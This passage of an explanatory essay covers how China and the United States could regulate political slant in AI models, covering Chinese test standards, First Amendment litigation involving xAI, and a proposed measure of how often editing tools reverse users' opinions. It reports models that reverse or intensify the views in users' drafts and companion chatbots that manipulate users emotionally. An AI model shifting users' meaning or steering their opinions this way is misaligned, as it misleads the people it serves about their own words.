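China's government requires generative AI services for the public to uphold the "core socialist values", rather than asking companies to remove values from their models. The official list of twelve values includes patriotism, harmony, equality and the rule of law. The requirement is in the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, which also prohibit content that incites people to subvert state power or undermines national unity. If a service produces prohibited content, the company must stop it and correct the problem, for instance by retraining the model.

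A 2024 technical standard turned these requirements into tests. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of its model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of another set, which includes questions about China's political system and history. A company therefore can't comply by making its model refuse all questions about politics.

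These rules apply to accidental slant because they judge the content, not the company's intention. If a model criticises the political system because its training text did, the company is still responsible. But the rules reduce only departures from the official position. They don't limit the model's influence on users, so an answer that moved every user towards the official values would pass. So would an enthusiastic edit of a post about AI in schools, unless it conflicted with one of those values.

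China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on July 15, 2026, focus more on how a system exerts influence. They cover services that imitate a human personality and form an emotional connection with users. A December 2025 draft would have banned systems from using emotional manipulation to push people into unreasonable decisions, and would have required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. These provisions resemble Europe's ban on manipulation, but the draft also called for training data that reflects the core socialist values, so a companion chatbot could face both limits on how it influences people and instructions about which values to convey.

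### What an American government can demand

The First Amendment to the US Constitution makes both kinds of rule much harder to impose on private companies. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social networks moderate posts. It sent the cases back to lower courts without a final decision on the laws, but the majority wrote that the government has no business deciding the right balance of private expression, or trying "to 'un-bias' what it thinks biased". A law ordering LinkedIn to make its edits politically balanced would face this objection.

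It is less clear whether the First Amendment protects a slant that nobody chose. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that it does, relying on a 1995 case about a parade in which the Court held that speakers keep their rights even if they combine many voices and have no particular message. A language model also combines many voices. However, parade organisers decide which groups to admit, whereas a developer may not know that its model favours nuclear energy. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that a company's claim might be weaker if it left decisions about content to an AI tool.

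This could give accidental slant less protection than deliberate slant. But a company that learnt of the slant and decided to keep it could then claim it as its own expression. And a law requiring different wording would still dictate the output of a private company's product, however the original wording came about.

A dispute over a 2024 Colorado law raised some of these questions. The law required developers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. xAI sued on April 9, 2026, before the law took effect. The company claimed that the law would force it to change Grok's training, prompts and outputs to match the state's positions on contested subjects (Cahill, 2026, *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*). It also argued that developing a model is itself an "expressive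 act" (JURIST, *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*).

That argument is stronger for a chatbot's political answers than for a system that rejects job applicants. An employer can't defend racial discrimination by calling its hiring software expressive, so a court could uphold a law like Colorado's and still strike down one about political balance. Colorado's law would not have covered the edited post, because improving a post doesn't determine whether anyone gets a job or a loan.

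The court never ruled on the speech claim. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, and Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that a judge paused enforcement after a joint motion. Colorado then replaced the law. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* reports that the new version takes effect on January 1, 2027, after the state's attorney general has written detailed rules. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* describes an agreed order under which xAI can ask the court to block the replacement once those rules are final.

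Later litigation hasn't settled the matter either. xAI also challenged Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create realistic nude images of people. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that in September 2026 a court refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited too long to sue. The company has appealed.

Rules that require only disclosure can raise free-speech problems too. California requires developers to publish a summary of the data they trained their models on, and xAI claims that this violates the First Amendment (Simpson 2026, *xAI v. Bonta*). Courts give governments more freedom to make businesses disclose uncontroversial facts. A list of datasets might qualify, but a statement that a model leans 5 points to the left might not, because people disagree about where the midpoint is.

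Governments have more freedom as buyers than as regulators, which is why Executive Order 14319 could set conditions on the models that federal agencies purchase. But in 2013, the Supreme Court held that the government could not use funding to make organisations adopt its views outside the programme it was paying for. A federal agency can therefore specify how its own writing tool should behave, but it would struggle to use the contract to control what the same company offers on LinkedIn.

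### What a rule on unintended slant would measure

A ban on manipulative techniques requires officials to show how a system influenced people, and an accidental slant may involve no forbidden technique. Rules about content can cover accidents, but the government then has to define acceptable content, as China does. Procurement rules apply only to what the government buys. Rules about process, such as Article 34, require companies to look for risks without prescribing an answer, and seem the best fit for unintended slant. But unless these rules specify a test, companies can choose their own.

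Regulators could test an editing tool by comparing edited posts with their drafts and counting how often the tool reverses each side's opinion. Suppose a rule allowed the two sides' reversal rates to differ by at most 2 percentage points. In the tests by Tsirtsis and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna reversed 0.9% of posts in favour of feminism and 18.8% of posts against it, so it would fail on that topic. On Donald Trump, the figures were 2.7% and 3.6%, so it would pass.

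Gemma 3 12B would also satisfy the rule on Trump, with 7.9% and 7.7%, even though it reversed far more posts on both sides. So the rule would need a separate limit on the total number of reversals. It would also need to measure the average change in opinion, because a tool can make every cautious supporter enthusiastic without reversing anyone's position.

An official could apply this test without taking a view on feminism or Trump, because the aim would be to preserve the user's meaning, whatever it was. That might also make the rule easier to defend in an American court. But when the user hasn't written a draft, as when someone asks a chatbot whether schools should use AI, the test becomes a rule about which answers are acceptable.

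A regulator also needs to know how many people see the resulting posts. An average shift of 1 point across ten million posts could matter more than a shift of 10 points across a thousand posts. The law could require large platforms to cooperate with community-by-community trials of new writing tools to test whether people's opinions had shifted as well.
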